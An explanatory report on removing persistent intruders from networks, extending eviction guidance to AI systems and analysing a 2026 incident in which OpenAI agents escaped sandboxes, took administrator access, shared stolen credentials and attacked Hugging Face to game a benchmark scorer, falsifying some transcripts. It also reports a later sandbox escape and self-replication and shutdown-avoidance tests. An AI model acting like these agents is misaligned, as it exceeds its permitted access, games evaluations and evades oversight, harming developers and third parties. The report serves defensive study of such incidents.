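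Responders also need to preserve evidence before they clean anything. Reinstalling a machine erases its memory and files, which may be the only record of where the intruder went next. In the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), agencies from five countries list cleaning machines before preserving evidence as a common mistake. They recommend keeping logs for at least a year, while many organisations keep them for only 90 days.

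Containment stops the intrusion from spreading. Security software can isolate a machine automatically, and Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider letting their internet and cloud providers act against some attacks without asking first. Under CISA's SolarWinds plan, an agency disconnects its whole network from the internet for three to five days. It may disconnect only the compromised machines and accounts if it can definitively identify all of them. That is difficult when an intruder has many stolen credentials, because the intruder's activity often looks like ordinary work.

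While the network is disconnected, responders remove the backdoors they have found, reload clean software on network devices and cancel any second-factor registrations they can't account for. They then reinstall every computer the intruder altered. A computer may not need reinstalling if the intruder only read files on it, but responders should treat any credentials on a compromised machine as at risk. They should also treat any system the intruder later reached with those accounts as compromised.

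Some equipment may be impossible to clean. CISA's *Remove Known Malware* recommends rebuilding or replacing hardware for infections that are hard to eradicate, such as rootkits, which hide deep inside a system. Nelson and colleagues say responders may need to replace the hardware of every compromised system if the intruder is highly sophisticated and investigators have not found all its methods. A utility like Littleton, which rebuilt its network from scratch, can replace its hardware more easily than a telecoms company with thousands of routers.

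Under CISA's plan, responders change most credentials after the rebuilding, including the passwords of all users, administrators and automated services, and the keys that manage network devices. They then restart every computer, check that each step is complete, and keep any unfinished machines off the network. Senior leaders decide when to reconnect, and the security team watches over the following days and weeks for signs that the intruders have returned. CISA asked for extended vigilance because these intruders had shown "extreme patience" in resuming their activity.

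### Why the order matters

Suppose an intruder has a program on an administrator's laptop that records what the administrator types. On Monday the company changes every password, which disrupts work for the day. On Tuesday the administrator logs in with the new password, and the program sends it to the intruder, who can again use the administrator's account.

Cleaning the laptop without changing the password also fails, because the intruder can log in with the old password and install the program again. The company has to finish both steps before the intruder can use the access that remains after the first. Disconnecting the network gives the company time to do this, because an outside intruder can't receive a new password or use an old one while the connection is down.

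Backups can also contain the backdoor. A company that restores its servers from a copy made in March may reinstall it if the intruder entered in January. Nelson and colleagues therefore recommend checking backups for signs of compromise before using them. A backup from before the intrusion would be safer, but the company may not know when the intrusion began if its logs don't go back far enough.

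Organisations appear to find it hard to carry out removal steps in the right order. When CISA released its free Eviction Strategies Tool in July 2025, Jermaine Roebuck, who leads its threat hunting, said that organisations had struggled for years to identify the right steps and "the correct sequencing of actions". A defender enters a description of what the intruder did, and the software suggests responses from a database of more than 100. Each entry explains the measure's purpose, the preparation it needs and what might go wrong. CISA says that defenders can produce a tailored plan within minutes, but the plan will leave out any foothold that investigators have missed.

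### Signing keys and identity systems

The hardest part of a network to recover is usually the system that decides who may log in. In many organisations this is Microsoft's Active Directory, which stores the accounts and issues a ticket to each user at login. It signs these tickets with a secret that belongs to one special account. An intruder who steals this secret can forge tickets for other users, so changing those users' passwords does not shut the intruder out.

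Replacing the secret takes two resets, because Active Directory stores both the account's current password and its previous one. After the first reset, the stolen secret becomes the previous password and may still work until the second reset removes it. Responders have to let the first reset reach every login server before starting the second, or they may disrupt legitimate logins. CISA warns that this can take a long time on a large network.

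The problem also extends to every computer that relies on the system. CISA wanted computers kept on as long as possible during the eviction so that they would receive the changes, and suggested confining remote workers' laptops to an isolated part of the network until someone had checked them. Each computer also has its own password, which it changes every 30 days by default. CISA told agencies to shorten this to two or three days during the eviction, which would cut the average remaining life of a password stolen at a random moment from 15 days to between 1 and 1.5 days.

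If an intruder has stolen a copy of the account database, the five countries' agencies say that responders must reset every user's password, even for accounts that show no suspicious activity. Volt Typhoon probably copied such databases from at least two victims, so those victims could not have removed the group by changing only the passwords they had seen it use.

Removal is also harder because many cloud services trust the organisation's own login system. The SolarWinds intruders used this trust to get past multifactor authentication and into Microsoft's cloud. CISA therefore told agencies to separate the cloud from their own systems, create administrator accounts that exist only in the cloud, and cancel all existing login tokens after securing the most powerful accounts. If they cancelled the tokens earlier, an intruder who still controlled one of those accounts could obtain new tokens.

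ANSSI, France's cyber security agency, has a separate guide to recovering the core of Active Directory, *Cyber attacks and remediation* (2025). Administrators normally log in through Active Directory, so those recovering it may need separate accounts and clean computers before they can begin. Responders don't face this difficulty with an ordinary server.

### Acting at once or waiting

Responders who find one foothold can remove it immediately, or leave it while they look for others and then remove them all together. Removing it immediately limits the harm the intruder can do through it, but may also alert the intruder, who can then hide the remaining footholds or create new ones.

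The five countries' agencies warn against changing passwords too early, because an intruder probably has several credentials and can use another, create more or forge authentication tickets. They also advise against blocking the intruder's internet addresses before the investigation is ready. The intruder can easily switch to new addresses, and the responders then lose sight of the activity they were following.

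*Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), an advisory from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), covers groups that overlap with Salt Typhoon. It recommends removing all of an intruder's access at once where possible. These groups keep several ways into a network, so according to the advisory, lasting removal may require responders to understand that access fully before they act. The groups also break into mail servers and administrators' accounts to check whether anyone has noticed them, so responders who discuss the investigation by company email may warn the intruder before they have removed anything.

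An invented example shows when responders benefit from waiting. Suppose an intruder has six footholds and responders know of one. Each week they investigate quietly, they have an even chance of finding each foothold that is still hidden. If they act before they have found all six, the intruder notices and keeps access for either 20 or 5 more weeks on average.

| Weeks of investigation before acting | Chance of having found all six | Average total access if a warned intruder stays 20 more weeks | Average total access if a warned intruder stays 5 more weeks |
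|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20.0 weeks | 5.0 weeks |
| 2 | 24% | 17.3 weeks | 5.8 weeks |
| 4 | 72% | 9.5 weeks | 5.4 weeks |
| 6 | 92% | 7.5 weeks | 6.4 weeks |
| 8 | 98% | 8.4 weeks | 8.1 weeks |

Responders should investigate for about six weeks before acting if a warned intruder would stay for another 20 weeks, but they should act at once if they would find the intruder again within 5 weeks. The two strategies break even when finding the intruder again would take about five and a half weeks, so the choice depends heavily on how hard a warned intruder would be to find again.

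The example counts every week of access as equally harmful. If the intruder is about to delete files or shut down a water plant, waiting a day may do more harm than months of quiet access later. Acting at once is also better when the data being stolen can't be replaced or made secret again, or when responders have good reason to think they have found every foothold. Nelson and colleagues suggest weighing how important the affected systems are, how far the attack has progressed, who the intruder is and how easily the organisation could recover.

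Waiting to remove an intruder makes more sense when the intruder is patient, has many footholds and is doing little immediate damage. Volt Typhoon fits that description fairly well, as would an AI that was only collecting access. But responders may misjudge what the intruder intends. Nelson and colleagues warn that deliberate delay can be dangerous because the intruder may gain more powerful access or reach other systems.

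Responders also have options between these two extremes. They can quietly reduce what a stolen account is allowed to do, which the five countries' agencies recommend when responders must not alert the intruder. They can also redirect the intruder into an isolated copy of a system and watch what happens there, though Nelson and colleagues advise consulting lawyers first.

Waiting to remove an intruder can put one organisation at risk for the benefit of others. Officials asked Littleton to leave Volt Typhoon in its network for about a month so that they could study the group's methods, and what they learned might have helped protect other utilities. Evicting an intruder at once can also put other companies at risk, because it may prompt the same group to hide its access to their networks.

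### How often removal fails

The evidence on failed removals comes mostly from individual cases. Intruders used stolen credentials that still worked to get back into the organisation that Volexity investigated, and attackers in Australia used an unpatched flaw to reinstall BADCANDY. These cases show two common ways that removal fails, but not how often it fails. CISA's SolarWinds plan gives no failure rate either, although CISA treats remaining risk as normal and asks agencies to report it to their leaders.

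A rate of repeat compromise would be hard to interpret even if a security company published one. A second detection might involve an intruder who never left, the same intruder returning through a new flaw, or a different intruder. Organisations that monitor their networks closely after an eviction would also detect more repeat compromises than those that don't, so they might appear worse at removal.

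Even a modest failure rate can add considerably to how long an intruder keeps access. If each eviction fails with probability f, and detecting the intruder again takes an average of D days, failed evictions add f/(1 − f) × D days of access on average. Suppose three evictions in ten fail. If D is 176 days, the average that corresponds to the 122-day espionage median, the intruder gains about 75 days. If close monitoring reduces D to 20 days, the gain falls to about 9 days. Halving the failure rate while D stays at 176 days would reduce the gain only to about 31 days.

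This may overstate the value of monitoring, because an intruder who has been evicted once is likely to be more careful. The copy of BRICKSTORM that made no contact until months after it was installed would have outlasted a few weeks of close monitoring. CISA's plan partly allows for this by giving agencies 60 days after reconnection to tighten control of their administrator accounts.

These sources also contain little data on how long full removal takes after detection. Nelson and colleagues write that when the previous edition of their guidance appeared in 2012, organisations usually completed response and recovery within a day or two, but that recovery now often takes weeks or months. ANSSI (2025) likewise describes effects on an organisation's systems that last several weeks or even months after a major incident. Both are general statements rather than measurements, and both include time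 spent restoring services, which may continue long after the intruder has lost access.

For SolarWinds, the US government gave agencies until 16 July 2021, or 90 days from discovering further activity by the intruders, to finish removing them. An agency that used the full 90 days could have left some access in place for that long after detection, which is about three-quarters of the 122-day median dwell time for espionage. The government considered this much time acceptable, but agencies may have taken more or less.

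### If the intruder is the organisation's own AI

The agencies wrote this advice to deal with human intruders who break in from outside. Much of it would still apply to an AI that an organisation runs itself, because a stolen password works the same way whoever stole it. CISA's tool matches its countermeasures to the intruder's actions, so a defender could also use it against an AI. But the organisation could also stop running the AI, a power it lacks over a foreign intelligence service.

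Stopping every instance of the model could largely remove the dilemma between acting and waiting. A stopped model can't detect the investigation or create new footholds, so responders can spend six weeks searching without giving it six more weeks of access. They would need to stop all the instances at the same time, along with any programs the model had started or scheduled, because an instance left running could react when the others disappeared.

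Stopping the model is much less effective if a hidden copy is running elsewhere. If the service suddenly stops, the copy might infer that its developer has discovered something, just as a human intruder would from a password reset. The organisation might still decide to stop the model at once, because an AI with broad access could do a lot of harm in a few weeks. The organisation should then expect that any surviving copy has detected the investigation.

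Responders would also need to secure the AI's weights, a step with no close equivalent when the intruder is human. They would need to stop further copies from leaving, which they could do by disconnecting the machines that hold the weights from the internet. They would also need to find out whether a copy had already left, and records of large data transfers could help with that. If a copy has left, the organisation can still make it less useful by replacing every credential it might have taken.

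The list of those credentials could be very long. Responders using CISA's method start with the credentials on a compromised server and trace them to every system they gave access to. For an AI, responders would start with everything it had permission to use and anything it had reached without permission. An AI that helps run a company's build system might be able to read the keys to dozens of services, and each of those services might hold further keys. Complete records of the AI's actions could shorten the list, but only if the AI had no way to alter them.

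Responders would also have to plan where the AI could not see them. Human intruders have to break into a mail server to learn about an investigation, but an AI assistant may already read the company's messages as part of its work. If the security team relies on the same model to search its logs, the model could hide evidence of its own actions, so the team might need to work without it or use an unrelated model.

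Rebuilding could also be harder. After a human intrusion, a company can restore a server from a backup made before the intruder arrived. But if an AI has been writing the company's software for a year, the last version it had no chance to alter is a year old. The company would have to give up a year of work or review what the AI wrote, and it could not realistically do either in the three to five days that CISA allows for disconnection.

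The last difference is that a developer will often want to run its model again after an intrusion because its products depend on it, whereas an employer can dismiss an employee who abuses authorised access and close the account. If the developer restarts the same weights with the same permissions, the intruder is back inside without having to break in, even if responders had otherwise removed it completely.

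## How long OpenAI's agents kept their access in the 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI had to remove its AI agents from parts of its research network. By then they had also broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a target program through a specified flaw. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. According to OpenAI's August technical report, most of the activity came from a research model that the company never planned to release. Agents running another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part.

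The agents were trying to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved in OpenAI's own trials, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI as outside investigators. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already worked out the codes they needed to submit, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI describes the aim more simply as finding the solutions. On either account, the agents used the access for a task that would end within days, and they had no evident reason to keep it afterwards.

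### The record of gains and losses

The sandboxes received software through Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI ran internally. Agents used this server to leave each other messages and to reach the internet, and they twice gained administrator control of it. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's chronology, but the date when access to Hugging Face ended comes from Hugging Face's timeline. All times are in UTC. "Up to" means that the exact end is unknown, so the duration is measured to the latest likely date.

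| Asset | Start | End | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First message board on the package server | 12 May | Late 4 July | About 53 days | An outage that the agents caused, then a shutdown |
| Two administrator accounts | 26 June | 5 July | About nine days | Shutdown of the server |
| Internet access through the rebuilt server | 8 July, 00:06 | About 20 July | Up to 12 days | OpenAI blocked the server and then removed it |
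| New message boards | 8 July, 16:01 | Early on 20 July | About 11 days | Responders disabled 311 repositories |
| Server tokens valid for one year | 9 July | About 20 July | Up to 11 days | Removal of the server |
| Outside computer used as a base | 9 July, 08:30 | 13 July, 14:14 (last recovered action) | At least four days | Probably Hugging Face's response |
| Access inside Hugging Face | 11 July, 04:38 | 13 July, 14:14 | About two and a half days | Hugging Face cut network access |
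| Hugging Face's internal credentials | From 11 July | By 16 July, for those it had identified | Up to five days | Rotation |
| Signing key for the rebuilt server | 13 July, 08:46 | 19 or 20 July | About six days or slightly more | Clean-up and removal of the server |
| Another administrator account | 19 July, 16:48 | 20 July, 00:55 | About eight hours | Deletion by responders |

A token can become useless long before it expires. OpenAI removed the server that accepted the one-year tokens when at most 3 per cent of their validity period had passed.

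### Nine days as administrators

An agent started the first message board on 12 May by leaving a note asking for a file it needed for its task. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login for the package server, so the agent did not have to break in. By 26 May agents had also used the server to reach the internet. Around that time an internal team at OpenAI noticed both the notes and some forbidden internet access, but the notes continued for more than five weeks.

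On 26 June agents exploited a flaw to gain administrator access and created two accounts within half an hour. The next day a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that its agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. OpenAI does not give their reasons. The alert may have seemed less serious because a test of hacking ability produces activity that looks like hacking.

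The dwell time for the administrator accounts was little more than a day if the alert on 27 June counts as detection, though the access lasted about eight days after the alert. The dwell time was about nine days if detection means finding evidence of the administrator access itself. Breach statistics could record either figure for this intrusion.

Stopping the evaluation on 27 June would have cut off the agents in that run but left the accounts in place. Agents in other runs might still have used those accounts, since agents were already sharing credentials on the message board. Deleting the accounts ends access for every agent that relies on them, whichever run it is in.

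The agents' heavy use of the server helped to end this access. It made the server unavailable late on 4 July, and responders restoring it the next day found signs that somebody had taken administrator control. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI's description of the investigation mentions one unauthorised account, although its chronology lists two. The shutdown cut off both accounts, whether or not the responders knew about the second.

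It also ended the message board, the route to the internet and the programs that agents had installed on the server, because all of them depended on one machine.

OpenAI says the people leading its detection and response did not realize that the message board existed or why it mattered, even though the staff who responded on 27 June had identified it. The company concedes that some early signs could have led to a faster response.

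### Access regained within days

OpenAI brought a rebuilt package server online at 01:16 on 6 July. OpenAI had blocked the flaw that gave agents administrator access and stopped giving new workloads the shared login. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed that afternoon. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July.

| What the agents had lost | When they regained it | Time since the rebuilt server came online |
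|---|---|---|
| Contact with the internet | 8 July, 00:06 | 47 hours |
| A shared message board | 8 July, 16:01 | 63 hours |
| A relay to arbitrary outside addresses | 9 July, 08:46 | 80 hours |
| Administrator access | 13 July, 08:46 | Just over seven days |

The agents probably needed less than the full 47 hours, because evaluations were paused for part of that time. The first contact came no more than about 24 hours after evaluations resumed. Blocking the old route had not been enough, because the agents found another one through flaws in the server that its maker did not yet know about.

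The agents took longer to regain administrator access, and OpenAI records failed attempts after 9 July. The rebuild was therefore followed by about a week without a known administrator compromise, but it kept the agents off the internet for only a day or two. They got back online sooner because OpenAI was running so many of them. Wijk and colleagues say that the experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, and only one had to find a route to the internet and post it for the others to use it.

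Agents could act as administrators from 26 June to 4 July and from 13 July to 20 July, assuming the stolen signing key worked throughout the second period. That is about 15 of 23 days, or almost two-thirds, although no account with known dates lasted more than nine days. The 23 days begin with the agents' first success, so the share would be lower over a longer period.

The research model may also have kept behaviour it learned before the shutdown. OpenAI says it had trained the model while the first message board and internet route were available. The company reviewed the training records and found that one run had rewarded agents for probing their surroundings beyond the assigned task, and that they did this more as the run went on. Sharing of forbidden data between agents also rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this training probably made it more obvious to the agents that they could use the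 server as a message board. Restoring a clean server removes accounts and backdoors but doesn't change what a model has learned, so a developer would have to retrain the model or stop using it.

The agents also found new credentials easily because other people had left them in public. On 9 July they found a login for an outside storage service in an archive of pasted text and were using it 45 minutes later. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Agents had found six others in May. GitGuardian found that most leaked secrets keep working for years, which helps explain why such searches succeed. An intruder that can find a working credential within hours has less need to steal one early and store it.

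### Two and a half days inside Hugging Face

Published accounts give different lengths for the attack because they measure from different starting points. Hugging Face's own reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), gives roughly two and a half days inside the company's systems, according to passages on a link-sharing page by skybrian, *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Those days fall within a record of agent actions that runs from 9 July to 13 July. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives about four and a half days for the whole campaign, and Willison's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gives five. The longer figures include time the agents spent on someone else's computer, preparing the attack.

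That computer belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and an agent first ran its own commands there at 08:30 on 9 July. It had no direct connection to Hugging Face's internal network, but the agents used it to store tools and send requests. During its response, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from this computer and built its reconstruction on them. Sharing a base saves agents work, but it also lets investigators learn about all of them from one place.

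OpenAI's agents took the first internal secrets from Hugging Face at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. Within 26 minutes the secrets were on the agents' message board, where agents in other runs could use them. The agents ran their first confirmed command on one of the company's machines at 16:07. Less than 13 hours later, according to OpenAI, they had administrator-level or similarly deep access to several groups of machines.

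Few of the agents' individual steps had to last. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions over 108 hours, roughly 160 an hour, and most of them achieved nothing. The agents worked through sandboxes that soon shut down, and each new sandbox started without their tools, so they rebuilt the tools and found their communication channels again. In the steady-stock formula, r/λ, the rate of gain (r) and the rate of loss (λ) were both high. A foothold that lasted an hour could still be useful if another agent had saved the results.

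The agents often saved files from the attack in public. *Dead drops in public*, a threat-intelligence company's article in SC Media, reports that the company's monitoring found 544 of these files in two public repositories. The agents had uploaded them over 8 hours and 36 minutes, about 8 per cent of the campaign's duration. That period is how long the agents chose to use the repositories. The files evidently remained available for some time after the last upload, because the company retrieved 510 of them.

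Hugging Face ended the intrusion on Monday 13 July. The last recovered action came at 14:14, after its security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, says the company detected the compromise earlier that week with the help of language models that sorted its security alerts. It says the company had since removed the footholds, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials it knew the agents had taken. If detection came on the Monday, removal took less than a day, and dwell time and access lifetime were almost the same. The agents' total stay was close to the three-day median in Sophos' cases.

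Hugging Face also changed its alerting so that a serious signal would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The change suggests that the agents may have kept their access longer because of the weekend, though the company does not say so.

Hugging Face's response may not be the only reason the attack ended when it did. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs had stopped early on 12 July, including a large part of two batches that had started at different times, but they do not know why. Activity on the message board fell sharply towards the end of 13 July. The agents' access therefore lasted two and a half days under both Hugging Face's response and the agents' own time limits, and it might have lasted longer if all of them had kept running.

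### A stolen key that a different model used

On 13 July agents broke into the rebuilt package server and stole the key it used to sign administrator tokens. They then made their own token, which the server accepted. They left the encrypted key, the means to decrypt it and code for making tokens on the same server, in storage that anyone could read without logging in.

Six days later, in a separate evaluation, agents running another internal model found these files. They decrypted the key and made a new administrator token. OpenAI says that the second model came from the same family as its next release, Astra, but had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. These agents had not helped steal the key, but they could use it because the server still accepted it and the instructions were stored with it.

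No agent had to maintain a backdoor during those six days, because a file on a shared server can remain until somebody deletes it, even though an agent normally stops when its run ends. OpenAI did not yet know about the theft, so, as with Microsoft's key from 2016, only routine rotation could have made the copy worthless in time, and it would have had to happen within those six days.

The case is clear evidence that an AI system can use a leftover secret that it did not steal. It is weaker evidence that one AI would deliberately leave assets for another, because although agents shared tools and credentials on purpose in July, OpenAI does not report that anyone left the key for this model. The evidence also comes only from OpenAI, since Wijk and colleagues did not examine events after 13 July.

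The second group gained far more access than the key alone would have given them. At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual requests to its identity systems. By 14:43 agents had used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from a central store, including credentials for the monitoring tool. At 15:59 they took full control of the machine that ran the package server, and at 16:48 they created another administrator account. Responders began to stop the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

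The account lasted eight hours, but the secrets could have been useful for much longer to anyone who kept a copy. OpenAI's report does not say when the company replaced them. A defender who considered only how long the account lasted would miss this, as would one who judged how serious the June intrusion was by how long its two accounts lasted.

### The clean-up

In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages, and shut down six groups of programs they had started. OpenAI gives a creation time for only one of the 22 accounts. If all 22 were on the rebuilt server, probably none had existed for more than a week, because the agents had no known administrator access there before 13 July.

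Deleting only the account created on 19 July would have left 21 others. OpenAI reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised and began rebuilding the entire cluster, including its database and storage. It also blocked ExploitGym, at first cut off all outbound connections from the sandboxes, and later removed the package server from that environment. Most of this is standard practice for removing intruders, but OpenAI could also stop the agents from running.

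On 20 July, responders examining files from the agents' outside storage account found Hugging Face credentials and asked the company to cancel them. OpenAI discovered that it was responsible for the attack through this request (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). The agents' copies of the credentials had survived for about a week after the attack ended, but Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials in its own response, so at least those two no longer worked.

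Stopping the models took longer than removing the accounts. By 23 July OpenAI's teams had reported that all work involving this family of research models had stopped, and the company had restricted access to the weights. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the main model involved and models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down another checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) from the same family, which had been handling little traffic.

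That checkpoint had remained in use for nine days after the first containment measures and six days after the reported shutdown of the whole family. Its low traffic appears to have made it easy to overlook. OpenAI had made the checkpoint and was running it on its own systems, so it was not a hidden copy, and OpenAI does not link it to any attack. But a developer that cannot immediately list every running version of its own model would presumably find a hidden version even harder to locate.

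OpenAI then moved the model family's checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations. It now decides separately for each kind of work whether a model may run again, and adds restrictions on the model's network access. This at least addresses the risk that a model shut down after an intrusion will be run again with the same access.

### Why the durations do not fit a patient AI

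Conspicuous activity led to all three main discoveries at OpenAI. The agents scanned the network in June, overloaded the package server in July and later made unusual requests to identity systems. An AI that had created one administrator account and left it alone would not have been discovered in these ways. The group was also far more active than Volt Typhoon, which kept its activity low. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

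The agents tried to conceal some of what they did. They encrypted files, and Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts and found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7 per cent of them, though only on a small scale. The agents were worried about the automated scorer, and OpenAI saw little evidence that they were trying to deceive human reviewers. OpenAI also says that none of the falsification it observed affected the logs its monitors use. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how long agents could stay hidden from people if they tried.

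Other features of the incident probably made the access last longer than it would elsewhere. OpenAI was running the agents without its usual safeguards, in a setting where hacking attempts were part of the task, and it kept supplying new agents after the first shutdown. An AI doing office work would look suspicious much sooner if it scanned the network. OpenAI also found that the agents' tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran the test with the instructions and software from its public products, but this result doesn't show how long agents that did gain access would keep it.

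The sample is also too small to give a useful loss rate. Three administrator accounts have known start and end times. Two lasted about nine days and one lasted eight hours, an average of about six days. But the first two ended in the same shutdown, so the average depends on only two separate events, and the timing of both was determined by something the agents had done to attract attention.

Even the detailed record has gaps. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them extremely long, and analysed them largely with AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They also say their data missed a small part of the activity. The table would omit any access route that no agent mentioned and no log recorded, and such a route could have lasted longer than any of those listed.

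OpenAI believes it would now catch a similar attack sooner. It has expanded its monitoring of models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write before they act, and says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible for these agents, which wrote openly about their attempts to cheat. However, OpenAI tested the system retrospectively, when it already knew what to look for. The system would help less against a model that did not write down its plans.

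### The September escape

Faster detection shortens access only if somebody acts on it. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff should pause a suspicious activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes a lawsuit filed on 16 November over, among other things, an escape that happened after OpenAI had announced its security improvements. According to the complaint, an agent got out of its sandbox during a training run on 20 September and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

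No court has tested these claims. If they are accurate, the dwell time was a few minutes and the access lasted at least two hours, so nearly all of the access came after detection. The delay after detection was much shorter than the eight days that followed the June alert, but an agent working at the speed seen in July could take more than 300 actions in two hours.

The complaint also says that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly reported 27. These incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks, and many may have ended within minutes. The Hugging Face case has a detailed record because it harmed another company and drew outside investigators. Its durations may be much longer than those of the incidents that OpenAI stopped quietly. Nobody can estimate how long agent intrusions typically last until developers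 also publish start and end times for the ordinary ones.

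## Tests and estimates of how long a hidden copy of a model could last

OpenAI could end the July incident by switching off its own machines, but it could not switch off a copy of the model running on somebody else's hardware. No comparable public record exists for an escaped copy, so estimates of how long one would last rest on controlled tests, one assessment of agents inside AI companies, and what is known about the hardware that models need.

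### Copying in controlled tests

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues gave 32 AI systems ten attempts each to make a working copy of themselves on a second machine. Each system was a language model joined to a program that let it run commands. Eleven systems succeeded at least once, and the best two succeeded seven times out of ten. A model with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded three times.

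The instructions included the login details for the second machine, so none of these models had to break in. An attempt counted as a success once the copy answered a message, and the researchers then deleted both machines. They allowed 40 minutes for smaller models and two hours for larger ones, and compared this limit to the time before a supervisor notices an escape. Human intruders usually have days before anyone notices them, but nobody in the experiment was looking for the copies.

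Pan and colleagues also report some successes in harder situations. One system, while working on an unrelated task, learned that people intended to shut it down and copied itself without being told to. Another avoided a shutdown, but the researchers had told it to avoid being stopped.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tests the skills needed for replication separately. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 tasks in a set called RepliBench. The best model from early 2023 had a success rate below 5 per cent, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60 per cent. The tasks are simplified versions of real ones, such as passing identity checks at a financial service or buying computing power from a cloud company. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves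 onto a machine and keep their access to it.

A real escape would require success at every stage in turn. If a model had a 60 per cent chance at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says even a perfect score would not necessarily mean a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try to.

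*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) combined the break-in and the copying in one test. Without human help, a model had to get into a vulnerable server, copy a set of weights and the supporting software onto it, and start the copy. Qwen3.6-27B, an openly available model with 27 billion parameters, succeeded in 33 per cent of the runs in which it did not refuse. Qwen3.5-122B, an older and larger model, succeeded in 19 per cent.

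Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of the runs in which it did not refuse, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33 per cent. Both copied Qwen's weights rather than their own, which they could not reach. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so it succeeded in only 15 per cent of all its runs. The rates without refusals are more relevant to a misaligned AI, which would presumably not refuse to carry out its own plan.

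The copies could make further copies. In one run, after a single instruction, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes. In separate trials with Qwen3.5-122B, a first-generation copy succeeded in 9 per cent of attempts and a second-generation copy in 6 per cent. Three successes in a row would therefore happen about once in a thousand tries, although a copy that kept running could try again.

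| Test | What the researchers simplified | Best result | What happened to the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Supplied the login details | 7 of 10 attempts | The researchers deleted them after each attempt |
| AISI | Tested each skill separately | Over 60 per cent across 11 tasks | No continuous escape to follow |
| Air and colleagues | Named the target, which had one easy flaw and no security software | 81 per cent when copying another model, 33 per cent when copying itself | The researchers stopped the longest chain after three copies |

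Air and colleagues acknowledge that real servers would have defences such as firewalls and intrusion detection, and would rarely store login details where the test servers did. A model outside the laboratory would also have to find its own targets. These would need suitable GPUs, the chips that run AI models, which only a small fraction of servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think finding servers that are both suitable and vulnerable is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory, but they did not test this step.

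None of these tests measured how long a copy lasts while somebody is trying to remove it, and short tests could hardly do so. A copy with a 99 per cent chance of surviving each day has a half-life of 69 days, and one with a 95 per cent chance has a half-life of less than 14 days, but both would survive two hours more than 99 per cent of the time.

Two other tests come a little closer to measuring survival. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would set up an independent copy to escape an automated process that was shutting down the service it ran on. According to Air and colleagues, more than half of the models in that study attempted to replicate under such pressures. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a similar scenario, in which a program periodically shrinks running services to free up resources. But such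 a program does not search for copies, use one copy to find others, or change passwords, so a model that survived it could still be removed by a competent response team.

### METR's assessment of rogue deployments

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) deals more directly with survival. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used and monitored these models. METR judged whether agents working inside the companies between 16 February and 16 March could have started a rogue deployment, in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It also judged how well such a deployment would have withstood the companies' security measures.

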